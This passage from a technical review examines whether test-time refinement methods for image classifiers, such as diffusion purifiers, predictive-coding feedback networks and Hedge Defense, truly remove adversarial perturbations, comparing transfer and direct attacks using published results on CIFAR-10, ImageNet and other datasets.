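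His explanation is that a strong attack has already moved the image to a peak, where no nearby change can make the wrong label more probable. Another step towards that label gains nothing or overshoots, while a step towards the correct label can move the image off the peak. If so, the method should work best against thorough attacks, and the results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, refinement raised accuracy under PGD from 63.1% to 67.3%, but slightly lowered it under the cruder single-step FGSM attack, from 69.9% to 69.5%. With a PGD budget about a third of the usual size, refinement lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

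That pattern is a warning sign. A method that removes perturbations should also help against crude attacks, but this one's benefit seems to depend on where the attacker's optimiser tends to stop, and an attacker who knows this can stop elsewhere. Bibas tried an attack designed for the method, but on CIFAR-10 it left accuracy at 68.6%, making it weaker than the transferred attack, so the result doesn't settle whether an informed attacker could defeat the method. On handwritten digits, the designed attack was stronger than the transferred one, and the method's advantage over an ordinary adversarially trained network shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8.

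### Randomness in the refinement steps

Many purifiers add fresh random noise each time they run, so an attacker computes gradients through one draw of the noise and the model classifies the result under another. A perturbation that works under the first draw may fail under the second, even though the model is easy to fool with the noise fixed at any one draw.

The test is to use the same random draws for the attack and the final prediction. When Yuezhang and Wei did this with a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. Perturbations crafted for the same image under two different draws were nearly uncorrelated (0.08). The 40-step contrastive method of Mao and colleagues depends less on chance. Croce and colleagues found that fixing its random seed lowered accuracy under direct attack only from 58.4% to 56.4%.

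The standard remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. It lowered the diffusion purifier's accuracy to 59.3%, still far above 23.7%. Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimises a perturbation against the average of many purifiers, and the perturbation is then tested on a single one. The EOT perturbations had a correlation of 0.17 with those crafted for the actual draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also credits randomness with most of these purifiers' resistance, and concludes that the purifiers cannot effectively purify adversarial perturbations.

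Whether 23.7% is a fair score is a separate question, since a real attacker cannot usually predict the random draw. Let ξ stand for the draw. For any input,

average over ξ of [ min over δ of 1[f_k(x + δ; ξ) = y] ] ≤ min over δ of [ average over ξ of 1[f_k(x + δ; ξ) = y] ]

On the left, the attacker sees the draw before choosing δ, while on the right the attacker must choose δ first, which can only help the defender. The randomised purifier may therefore be safer in use than 23.7% suggests, since attackers who must choose in advance have only been shown to lower that figure to 59.3%. A defender can count this as protection, but it comes from the attacker's uncertainty and shouldn't be credited to the removal of perturbations.

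### Why success and failure count differently

A successful transfer settles the matter for that input. If f_k classifies x correctly and x + δ wrongly, then refinement has failed there by all three meanings of "undone": the label is wrong, enough of the perturbation survived to matter, and at least one perturbation within the budget works. No stronger attack could change this verdict. (If the steps involve randomness, this holds only for the draw tested.)

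A failed transfer rules out only one of the perturbations within ε. How much evidence it gives against the rest depends on how likely the attack would have been to succeed if f_k were vulnerable. With refinement B, success would have been certain, because the transferred attack is also the worst possible attack on f_k. With the two ResNet-50 networks, success was unlikely. The ordinary network was vulnerable on every image, but attacks transferred from the robust one failed 94.4% of the time.

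Suppose f_k is equally likely to resist every perturbation within ε or to be vulnerable, and that a transferred attack would fail against a vulnerable f_k 94.4% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one failed transfer raises the probability of resistance from 50% to 51.4%. A thousand failures would be much stronger evidence if they were independent, but a single shift in the decision boundary can cause all of them. Measuring the cosine between the gradients of f_0 and f_k on the perturbed inputs is a better way to strengthen the evidence.

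A successful transfer is conclusive, so the transfer test is worth running even when direct attacks on f_k seem to fail. Croce and colleagues give the example of a method by Alfarra and colleagues (2022) that adjusts an image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer. This does not change the answer, apart from rare numerical errors, so f_k has the same adversarial examples as f_0. But it makes the classifier highly confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and stalls attacks that depend on the loss. Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy under a range of attacks that did not include transfer. Examples transferred from f_0 reduced this to 63.7%, the same as the unrefined model's accuracy.

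### When the attacker cannot reach the refined model

A defender may reply that this matters only if someone can attack f_k directly. That is right if the attacker doesn't know that refinement takes place, and transfer accuracy is then a reasonable estimate of security against the attacks tested.

An attacker who suspects refinement can build a stand-in for it. Wang and colleagues tested this on eight purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. They first attacked the classifier alone with PGD, as a transfer test does. Then they attacked the same classifier through a stand-in, a light diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, averaging over its randomness. They never used the target purifiers' gradients or outputs while crafting the attack. The budget was 4/255, and these are the success rates for some of the targets:

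| Target purifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 58.0% |

The average across all eight purifiers rose from 16.5% to 79.5%. The paper's own averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, also include the classifier with no purifier. DiffPure would have scored 94% accuracy on these images in an ordinary transfer test, and an attacker who had never seen its output would have reduced that to 36%. Each attack took 2.3 minutes per image.

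The choice of stand-in matters a lot. When Wang and colleagues attacked through a simple mean filter instead, they fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, hardly more than with no stand-in. They argue that a weak purifier lets through many kinds of change, so an attack crafted on it relies partly on changes that a stronger purifier will suppress. The attacker in these experiments also had the exact classifier used after the purifier. That matches the transfer test, which assumes access to f_0, but it overstates the attacker's access when a system's owner keeps the classifier private as well.

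Non-transfer is more reliable in some settings. Among four robustly trained classifiers with different architectures, PGD examples crafted on one fooled the others only 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time. So a defender can sometimes rely on secrecy, but has to test that protection with attacks crafted on plausible stand-ins for f_k. Attacks crafted on f_0 alone cannot show how long the protection would last once an attacker guessed the kind of refinement.

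## Networks that refine their internal state

Some networks leave the image and the weights unchanged and revise the activations that the image produces. Many of these designs borrow from predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience. It holds that higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower areas and use the prediction errors to correct themselves. An artificial version runs in a loop:

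1. A first forward pass turns the image into activations, and then into a score for each label.
2. Feedback connections, which run from the output back towards the input, reconstruct the activations of an earlier layer from those scores.
3. The network moves the earlier layer's activations towards the reconstruction.
4. Another forward pass from the revised activations gives new scores, and the loop repeats.

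f_0 is the answer after the first forward pass, and f_k is the answer after k rounds of feedback. (Deep equilibrium models go further and repeat an update until the activations stop changing.)

### The update in CNN-F

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a convolutional network with feedback, CNN-F. Its central update is

h ← h + η(g − h)

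Here h is the set of activations, or features, that the first few layers compute from the image. The feedback connections reconstruct those features as g, and η is the step size. At η = 1, the reconstruction replaces h completely. At η = 0.1, the value in the paper's main experiments, h moves a tenth of the way towards g in each round. If g stayed fixed, two rounds would move h only 19% of the way, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

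The network makes similar updates in its later layers. The feedback also changes how individual units respond. An ordinary unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Where the reconstruction is negative, a CNN-F unit instead passes on the absolute value of negative values.

The loop could remove a perturbation because the feedback connections were fitted to natural images. Features that don't belong to any natural image should be missing from g, so moving towards g should weaken them. But g depends on the first forward pass, which the attack has already disturbed. If the attack has raised the score for "cat" above that for "dog", the feedback will reconstruct mostly cat-like features. Huang and colleagues feed back the scores of all the labels, not only the highest, so "dog" still has some influence. The feedback also uses a record of which units the attacked image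 activated. The loop could therefore correct the error or reinforce it.

### Attacks on the first and last outputs

Huang and colleagues attacked CNN-F in two ways and measured accuracy after the feedback in both cases. The "first" attack uses the scores from the first forward pass, without feedback, so it tests transfer from f_0 to f_k. The "end-to-end" attack uses the final scores and includes every round of feedback, so it attacks f_k directly.

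In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, CNN-F ran two rounds of feedback and the budget was 8/255. Huang and colleagues compared it with a plain convolutional network (CNN) and averaged the accuracies over three training runs:

| Attack | Plain CNN | CNN-F, last output | CNN-F, average of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
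| PGD, end to end | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA, end to end | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Examples crafted on the plain CNN | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

The plain CNN has only one output, so it scores the same under both versions of each attack. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the image and measuring how the output scores change, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the network.

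CNN-F's accuracy is 48.90% on adversarial examples made against its own first pass. Its accuracy under end-to-end PGD differs by only 0.45 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Taken alone, the two PGD results suggest that refinement gives the model no new weaknesses, since an attacker gains nothing by targeting the final output.

SPSA, by contrast, does more damage when it targets the last, refined output, leaving 51.46% accuracy compared with 68.75% when it targets the first pass. CNN-F therefore has weaknesses that the SPSA attack on the first pass misses.

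End-to-end PGD probably did not work well against CNN-F. PGD lowers accuracy 24 points more than SPSA does on the plain CNN, but only 2 points more on CNN-F's last output. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sending gradients back through the loop weakens the attack. CNN-F's worst-case accuracy could therefore be well below 48.90%.

The problem is clearer in variants of CNN-F that reconstruct the features of an earlier layer:

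| Feedback reconstructs the features after | PGD on the first pass | PGD, end to end | SPSA, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 46.03% | 60.48% | 64.14% |
| Block 4 | 47.97% | 56.40% | 58.75% |
| Block 5 (main experiment) | 48.90% | 49.35% | 51.46% |

For the variant that reconstructs block 3, the direct attack left accuracy 14 points higher than the transferred attack did. A working direct attack would do at least as well as the transferred one, because the attacker could reuse the transferred perturbations. In another variant, which gave clean images more weight in training and averaged its outputs, accuracy was 44.60% under the first-pass attack and 68.76% under end-to-end PGD. Reporting only the end-to-end figure would have overstated robustness by at least 24 points.

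The variants also rank in opposite orders under the two kinds of attack. Moving from block 3 to block 5 raises transfer accuracy by about 3 points but lowers accuracy under the two direct attacks by 11 and 13 points. The transferred attack gives the lowest accuracy in every row, so block 5 ranks higher on the available bounds, though a stronger direct attack might change that order.

### Transfer from a separately trained network

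Huang and colleagues crafted the adversarial examples behind the table's 66.19% on the plain CNN, which they had trained separately and which has different weights from CNN-F. The figure therefore does not measure transfer from CNN-F's own unrefined version. CNN-F could resist these examples because of its feedback or because its first pass differs from the plain CNN.

CNN-F's accuracy is 66.19% against attacks computed on the plain CNN, but 48.90% against attacks computed on its own first pass. A gap of this size can occur without feedback, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack. The 66.19% is therefore weak evidence that feedback removes perturbations.

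### Training on first-pass attacks

The 48.90% comes from the right source, but it is hard to interpret because of how Huang and colleagues trained CNN-F. They attacked its first pass with seven steps of PGD and trained the network to classify the resulting images correctly. They also trained the feedback on an attacked image to reproduce the features of the clean image. The main transfer test again used PGD on the first pass, so the network had already been trained on the same kind of perturbation.

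This training could raise the final score without making refinement more useful. It could make the first pass harder to fool, leaving the feedback less to correct. The feedback could also learn to undo first-pass perturbations while other perturbations within the budget remain just as effective.

Separating these effects requires the accuracy of CNN-F's first output under the first-pass attack, but the published results give only the accuracy of the last output and of the average of all outputs. Feedback would have added 0.9 points if the first output scored 48%, but 18.9 points if it scored 30%. The plain CNN's 42.31% can't substitute for the missing figure, because CNN-F had extra training on clean images and on reconstruction in addition to feedback. The 6.6-point gain therefore reflects the combined effect of feedback and the extra training.

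The averaged output provides indirect evidence that the feedback added little. Its accuracy under first-pass PGD is only 0.2 points below that of the last output, even though, assuming the average includes the first pass, it contains the attacked scores. If the last round had corrected many images that had badly fooled the first pass, averaging would probably have lowered accuracy more. A small change between rounds would also fit the small step size.

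A cleaner experiment would train the network on unperturbed images only, then attack its first pass and measure accuracy after each round.

### Evidence that feedback restores predictions and images

Huang and colleagues ran such an experiment on a smaller scale. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They attacked the network's first pass with 40 steps of PGD and varied the number of feedback rounds at test time. Accuracy rose over the rounds, more so at higher attack budgets. This is a proper transfer test with several values of k, and training on attacks cannot explain the gain.

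It still doesn't show that the refined network resists other perturbations. Huang and colleagues also attacked this network end to end, but that attack was again weaker than the one on the first pass, so it was a poor test of the final output.

On a larger Fashion-MNIST network trained on attacks, with one round of feedback and a perturbation budget of 0.1, end-to-end PGD was slightly stronger than PGD on the first pass. CNN-F's last output scored 79.19% under first-pass PGD and 78.34% under end-to-end PGD, compared with 77.09% for the plain CNN. Attacking end to end reduced CNN-F's advantage from 2.1 points to about 1.3.

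Huang and colleagues also looked for signs that the feedback restores the image itself. They took a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible images, centred on one validation image, and plotted the direction in which feedback moved points on it. The feedback moved points across decision boundaries towards the validation image. They also showed restored versions of images they had blurred or covered with noise.

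Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. For images attacked with PGD, the highlighted area changed between a wrong answer in the first round and a correct answer in the second.

These examples make restoration plausible, but they don't measure how much of an adversarial perturbation remains. The slice covers two of the 784 directions in a Fashion-MNIST image, and an attacker can use all 784. The blurred and noisy images show that feedback can clean up damage, but that damage wasn't designed to fool the network. A stronger test would measure r_j, the share of the perturbation left in the features h after each round.

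### Predify and the effect of more steps

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added feedback connections to two image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They froze the classifiers' weights and trained the feedback only to reconstruct the activations that clean images produce, without using any attacks. At step 0, the combined network gives exactly the same answers as the original classifier, which makes it a very good f_0 for a transfer test.

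At each later step, the activations e_n of layer n change as follows:

e_n(t+1) = βWe_(n−1)(t+1) + λd_n(t) + (1 − β − λ)e_n(t) − α∇E_(n−1)(t)

The first term is the usual forward signal from the layer below, with forward weights W. The second is d_n, the reconstruction from the layer above, and the third keeps part of the layer's current state. The last term uses the gradient of E_(n−1), the error in reconstructing the layer below, to adjust e_n so that this error falls. The coefficients β, λ and α set the strength of the terms.

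In the attack experiments, β was 0.8, λ was 0.1 and α was 0.01, so the forward signal dominated. Predify also keeps the input image fixed, so any perturbation re-enters the network at every step. In CNN-F, the image enters only once, and its influence on h fades as h moves towards the reconstruction.

Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly at every step. For each image, they picked one wrong label as the attacker's target at every step. They ran two gradient attacks similar to PGD. They also attacked EfficientNetB0 on 100 images with HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels.

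On average, the attacks succeeded less often as the number of steps grew, though the trend reversed at a few perturbation sizes. Choksi and colleagues describe the curves as shifting "slightly to the right", meaning the attacker needed a slightly larger perturbation. They also say the networks remain far less robust than the best defences.

Choksi and colleagues do not state outright which step's output each attack used. They may have crafted the perturbations once at step 0 and reused them at later steps, which would be a transfer test. But they explain that they fixed the target label because the decision boundaries change at every step, which suggests they ran a new attack against each step's output. In that case the results measure direct attacks on f_0, f_1 and so on, and the transfer accuracy from f_0 to f_k is unknown.

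Under the second reading, Predify offers modest evidence of real correction, since its robustness improved slightly even when the attacker aimed at the refined output. The HopSkipJump result is useful because bad gradients cannot weaken that attack. But a targeted attack normally counts as a success only if the model gives the attacker's chosen label, so it would count as a failure if refinement changed the answer to another wrong label.

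Choksi and colleagues measured the removal of disturbances more carefully than Huang and colleagues did, but they used random noise. As the steps went on, the activations for noisy images moved closer to those for the clean images in every layer. Accuracy did not always improve with them:

| Noise level | VGG16, step 0 | VGG16, step 15 | EfficientNetB0, step 0 | EfficientNetB0, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
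| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

Fifteen steps of feedback lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy by 1.4 points at a noise level of 0.5 but raised it by 6.6 points at the highest noise level. The error in the reconstructed image fell by less than 1% at that highest level, so a network can classify more images correctly without restoring much of the image.

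An earlier predictive-coding network by Wen and colleagues (2018) would be a poor subject for a transfer test. Choksi and colleagues ran its code and found that it classified images at chance level in the early steps and became accurate only in the last few. It had been trained only on its final answer. An attack on its first output would have almost no correct answers to change, and the gradients of its early scores would reveal little about the final classifier.

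### A predictive-coding network in front of a classifier

Feedback can also run in a separate network that edits the image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (Ganjidoost and Orchard, 2024) trains a predictive-coding network, PCnet, to do this. Each layer of PCnet predicts the layer below, and the network changes its activations to reduce an energy, the sum of its squared prediction errors.

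PCnet first holds its input fixed at the attacked image until its activations settle. It then lets the pixels change too, and runs until everything settles again. The edited image goes to the classifier, so f_0 is the classifier on the attacked image and f_k is the same classifier on the edited one.

Ganjidoost and Orchard attacked only the classifier, so this is a transfer test. They used FGSM, PGD, a similar iterated attack called BIM, and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. These are the shares of attacked images that the classifiers got wrong:

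| Dataset and classifier | Attack | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | C&W | 73.95% | 11.60% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Average of the other three | 22.41% | 16.46% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | C&W | 99.96% | 17.48% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Average of the other three | 76.13% | 53.23% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | C&W | 73.03% | 37.99% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Average of the other three | 80.07% | 61.67% |

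On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, transfer accuracy was about 83% for C&W but only 47% for the other attacks. Ganjidoost and Orchard describe PCnet as ineffective against FGSM, PGD and BIM and leave the reason for future work. One likely reason is that C&W keeps the perturbation small, so it tends to stop just past the decision boundary, while the other attacks keep raising the loss within their perturbation budget.

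Results on images that PCnet misclassifies support this explanation. The table covers only images that PCnet classified correctly before the attack, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 22%. Ganjidoost and Orchard also tested images that PCnet had misclassified. PCnet mislabelled 95% of the C&W examples in this group, yet its edits lowered the convolutional network's error rate from 100% to 8%. PCnet evidently did not need to identify the object to restore the classifier's answer.

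A control experiment replaced PCnet's edits with a Gaussian blur. Blurring also helped the classifiers, though in most cases less than PCnet did, so simple filtering can explain some of the recovery but usually not all of it.

Ganjidoost and Orchard show the effect of successive steps only for single examples. In one, an attack makes a classifier read a 0 as a 3, and the classifier's confidence in 0 returns after PCnet has edited the image for several steps. The accuracies in the table are for images on which PCnet has already settled, so they can't be used to tell how many steps most images need.

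More steps could also make an error worse. Ganjidoost and Orchard compare PCnet's energy to a landscape with several valleys. PCnet moves an attacked image back towards the bottom and the correct label if the image is still in its original valley, but moves it further from the original if the perturbation has pushed it into another valley. An attacker who included PCnet in the optimisation could try to push the image into the wrong valley, but Ganjidoost and Orchard did not test this.

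### Feeding the output back to the pixels

In *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops*, Rafid and Sandu (2023) add a second network, the controller, to a classifier. The controller uses the classifier's first prediction to compute a correction to the image, and the classifier then processes the corrected image. They trained against attacks on this whole loop, which avoids the mismatch in CNN-F's training.

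They calculated that, in a simple linear system with a well-chosen controller, each extra pass multiplies the output error by the same factor, less than 1, so the error keeps shrinking. In their experiments with real networks, however, repeated passes through the controller "did not significantly improve the robust accuracy".

One possible reason is that the controller receives very little information. In its basic form for CIFAR-10, it turns ten label scores into corrections for 3,072 pixel values. If two perturbations produce the same ten scores, the controller returns the same correction for both, so it cannot exactly remove both. It may still move the image towards the correct side of the decision boundary.

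The method improved robustness on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. Against 20-step PGD, a wide residual network with feedback scored 73.10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.01% for ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 45.52% with feedback and 45.74% without. Rafid and Sandu did not attack the first prediction separately, so they have no transfer accuracy. They used only gradient attacks, and testing examples transferred from the first pass would have been an easy check on whether the feedback loop was masking gradients.

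### Recurrent vision models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on recurrent vision models often tests robustness on damaged images. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) found that a recurrent network needed 6 iterations to reach 60% accuracy at one level of image noise and 13 at a higher level. *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025) reports that predictive feedback helped a network divide noisy images into labelled regions. These results fit an earlier finding in *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (Alamia, Choksi and Mozafari, 2021) that smaller networks relied more on feedback as noise increased.

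Such tests show that extra computation can help with difficult images, but resistance to random noise is little evidence of resistance to adversarial perturbations.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports high accuracy under attack for a model that uses a design introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024). Each unit is an arrow of fixed length. At every step, the signal from the image and the directions of connected units turn the arrow, and groups of units gradually settle into a common pattern. If a perturbation disturbs only some of the units, the units connected to them may turn them back.

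Habibi and colleagues' network has three blocks that each run three steps. They trained it without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, it scored 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages gradients over 20 random draws. The same architecture without their self-supervised pretraining scored 64.98%. Letting each arrow rotate in four dimensions instead of two improved accuracy on clean images but sharply reduced robustness.

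This was a direct attack on the complete network, which is a harder test than a transfer attack. But it doesn't show how much the repeated steps contribute, because Habibi and colleagues didn't craft any adversarial examples on the network with fewer steps. They also tested examples transferred from a separate ResNet-50, but that result, like the 66.19% for CNN-F, depends on all the differences between two networks.

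No one appears to have published a test of whether attacks on the first step of a looped or recurrent vision model from 2025 or 2026 transfer to later steps. Habibi and colleagues' network could be tested by attacking it with one step per block, then running the resulting images with two and three. Because the network was trained with three steps throughout, the one-step version may classify clean images badly, and the test would then have the same problem as with Wen and colleagues' network. Training the model on clean images only to give a useful answer after every step would provide a working f_0 without also teaching the network to resist the attack.

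## Refinement that cleans the input or adapts the model

Feedback networks need connections that most classifiers lack. Other refinement methods work with an existing classifier and solve a small optimisation problem for each image. The true label is unknown at test time, so instead of the classification loss they minimise an auxiliary loss, which needs no label and tends to be low for clean images and high for attacked ones.

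### What the optimisation changes

In input purification, the optimisation changes the image:

1. It starts with a correction c that is zero or a small random change.
2. It adjusts c by gradient steps that lower the auxiliary loss L_aux(x + c), and keeps every pixel of c within a limit ε_d.
3. The ordinary classifier labels the corrected image, so f_k(x) = f_0(x + c).

The limit ε_d bounds the defender's correction just as ε bounds the attacker's perturbation δ. If ε_d is at least as large as ε, the defender's correction can be −δ, which cancels the perturbation exactly. But a correction that large can also make a correct answer wrong, as an attack of the same size can.

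In model adaptation, the optimisation changes the network and leaves the image as it is. It may add offsets to the activations for one image and then discard them, or it may update the weights. Weight updates usually carry over to later images, so an attacked image can also make the network less accurate on clean ones.

Both designs assume that lowering the auxiliary loss makes the correct label more likely. An attack on f_0 hardly tests this assumption, because it is computed without the auxiliary loss and may raise that loss as a side effect. An attacker who knows about the refinement can look for perturbations that keep the auxiliary loss low, or that make the refinement steps produce a wrong label.

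### The 2022 case study

The nine defences that Croce and colleagues evaluated in 2022 include examples of both designs. For six of them, this table compares accuracy without refinement, accuracy on transferred examples and accuracy under an attack on the complete model:

| Defence | Dataset and budget | f_0 under attack | f_k, attack on f_0 | f_k, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0% | 34.5% | 5.6% |
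| Self-supervised purification | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0% | 51.0% (FGSM) | 3.7% |
| AID-purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| AID-purifier | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| AID-purifier | SVHN, 12/255 | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |
| Hedge Defense | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Anti-adversary layer | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.7% | 63.7% | 66.6% |
| Score-based purification | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0% | – | 33.7% |

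The designers of self-supervised purification reported the 51.0%, and the other figures are from the case study's own tests. Every defence with a transfer figure, except the anti-adversary layer, scored higher than f_0 on transferred examples. Most of that gain disappeared under direct attack, and in three rows the refined model scored lower than the model without refinement.

### Offsets that correct the activations

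Chen and colleagues' closed-loop control adds offsets to a network's activations. It compresses and reconstructs each layer's activations, using either a small neural network or principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the main directions in which the activations of normal images vary. It then chooses offsets that reduce the reconstruction error.

With PCA, it is easy to see what this correction misses. Let P be the projection onto the retained directions, h a layer's activations measured from their average, and u the offset. The auxiliary loss for that layer is then

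‖(h + u) − P(h + u)‖²

If an attack changes h only along the retained directions, this loss stays the same and the refinement has nothing to correct. An attack on f_0 is not restricted to those directions, so part of the change it makes to h affects the loss.

Chen and colleagues reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 2/255. Croce and colleagues could not reproduce this exactly because the published description left out some settings. Their own version, on a small residual network, reached 34.5% accuracy against adversarial examples made by running 20 steps of PGD on the underlying classifier.

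The network can make mistakes even when the offsets aren't zero, so an informed attack doesn't have to drive them all to zero. Chen and colleagues had argued that it would, and that such an attack was therefore infeasible. Croce and colleagues repeated the 20-step attack with the same budget but used gradients from the final pass, offsets included, and accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%. The 25-point drop therefore came from taking the refinement into account. A stronger attack, APGD, reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

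### Purifiers with a learned auxiliary loss

Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to give consistent answers for altered versions of the same image, such as rotated copies. Their purifier uses the remaining inconsistency as its auxiliary loss:

L_aux(x) = ‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the alterations. The purifier takes five gradient steps to reduce this loss, repeats the process for eleven values of ε_d, and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

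Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. If the classifier labels both altered copies of a dog image as a cat, the auxiliary loss is low and the purifier leaves the mistake in place. An attack on f_0 targets only the unaltered image, so the classifier may still give different answers for the altered copies, which leaves a loss for the purifier to reduce.

For the direct attack, Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 steps that pushed all the intermediate images of the purification towards a wrong label. This reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The transferred attack, which left accuracy at 51.0%, was FGSM, which takes only one step. The two attacks therefore differ in their number of steps as well as in whether they target the purification directly.

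*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the effect of taking more attack steps from that of attacking the purifier. It lists the same purifier at 51.02% under FGSM and 51.42% under 20-step PGD. The FGSM figure is identical to that in the original transfer test, so Ma, Fu and colleagues probably also attacked the classifier without purification. If so, taking more steps against f_0 did not help the attacker, and most of the drop to 3.7% came from attacking the purifier as well.

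The AID-purifier (Hwang et al., 2021) learns its auxiliary loss from examples of attacks. A second network, the discriminator, takes the classifier's activations as input and estimates the probability that the image has been perturbed. The purifier then takes about ten gradient steps to lower that probability. The discriminator can only detect attacks that resemble its training examples, and lowering its estimate doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label the image correctly.

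On CIFAR-10, purification appeared to raise accuracy by 6.7 points when the attack was computed on f_0, but attacking the purified model directly left accuracy 5.5 points below that of f_0. On CIFAR-100, the apparent gain was 9 points and the loss was 5.1. These losses mean that some images withstand the attack on f_0 but fail when the purifier is in use, so the correction steps give an attacker another way to cause errors.

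Hwang and colleagues had also tried an informed attack, which combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output. It did no more damage than the attack that ignored the purifier. This suggests, as with CNN-F, that the informed attack was poorly optimised.

### Hedge Defense on three classifiers

Hedge Defense, by Wu and colleagues (2021), needs no additional network. It moves the image in the direction that raises the sum of the classifier's losses for all possible labels:

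c = argmax over ‖c‖∞ ≤ ε_d of Σ_j L(f_0(x + c), j)

Wu and colleagues expected wrongly classified images to have stronger gradients than correctly classified ones, so the 20 steps would easily change a wrong answer and have little effect on a correct one. Here ε_d is 8/255, the same as the attacker's budget.

Croce and colleagues applied the method to three classifiers with different levels of robustness. To reduce the cost of attacking all 20 steps, they crafted perturbations against a version with 5 steps and tested them on the full version. The last column counts an image as correct only if it withstood both attacks:

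| Classifier | f_0 under attack | Transferred from f_0 | Transferred from 5 steps | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

The apparent gain rises from 2.9 points for the most robust classifier to 9.1 for the least robust. In the last column, the change from f_0 is −2.0, 0 and +0.2 points. A 2-point loss on 1,000 test images is too small to prove that the method does harm, but there is no sign of the gain that appeared in the transfer test.

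The attack on the 5-step version is also a transferred attack, because the tested model takes 20 steps. It works better than an attack on f_0 because the 5-step version behaves more like the tested model. An attack through all 20 steps might lower accuracy further.

### When the attack on f_0 is itself weak

A transfer test can also overstate robustness when f_0 resists the attacker's method without being robust. Qian and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier and a discriminator together, and added a refinement that takes one gradient step towards images the discriminator rates as clean. They reported 65.07% accuracy against perturbations transferred from several models, at a budget of 8/255.

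In one of their results, perturbations computed on the unrefined classifier did less damage to the refined one than perturbations computed on a different network. Shared weights should normally make transfer easier, so Croce and colleagues suspected that the unrefined classifier was masking its gradients. It had scored 65.40% under a 100-step Carlini and Wagner attack, but a stronger set of attacks reduced it to 7.7%. The complete defence fell to 12.6% under direct attack.

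Refinement still gained 4.9 points over f_0 in that comparison. But most of the reported 65.07% did not come from refinement, since f_0 alone scored almost as high under weak attacks. Perturbations from an unrelated network are a useful check for this problem because they don't depend on the gradients of f_0.

### A layer that changes confidence but not answers

The anti-adversary layer, by Alfarra and colleagues, makes a classifier more confident in its first answer without changing that answer. It changes the image in two gradient steps that reduce the loss for the label the classifier first chose. If an attack makes f_0 call a dog a cat, the layer only increases the confidence in "cat", so f_0 has the same accuracy on transferred examples with or without the layer.

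Attacks that rely on confidence scores can still fail against f_k. Some of these attacks follow the gradient of the loss, while others make random changes and keep those that raise it. Suppose there are two labels, and the correct label's raw score is 2 points above the other's. The loss is then about 0.13, and small changes to the image measurably affect it. If the layer widens the gap to 20 points, the loss is about 0.000000002, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 1. Changes that bring the image closer to the boundary may then leave the computed loss the same, so the attack can't use the loss to find them.

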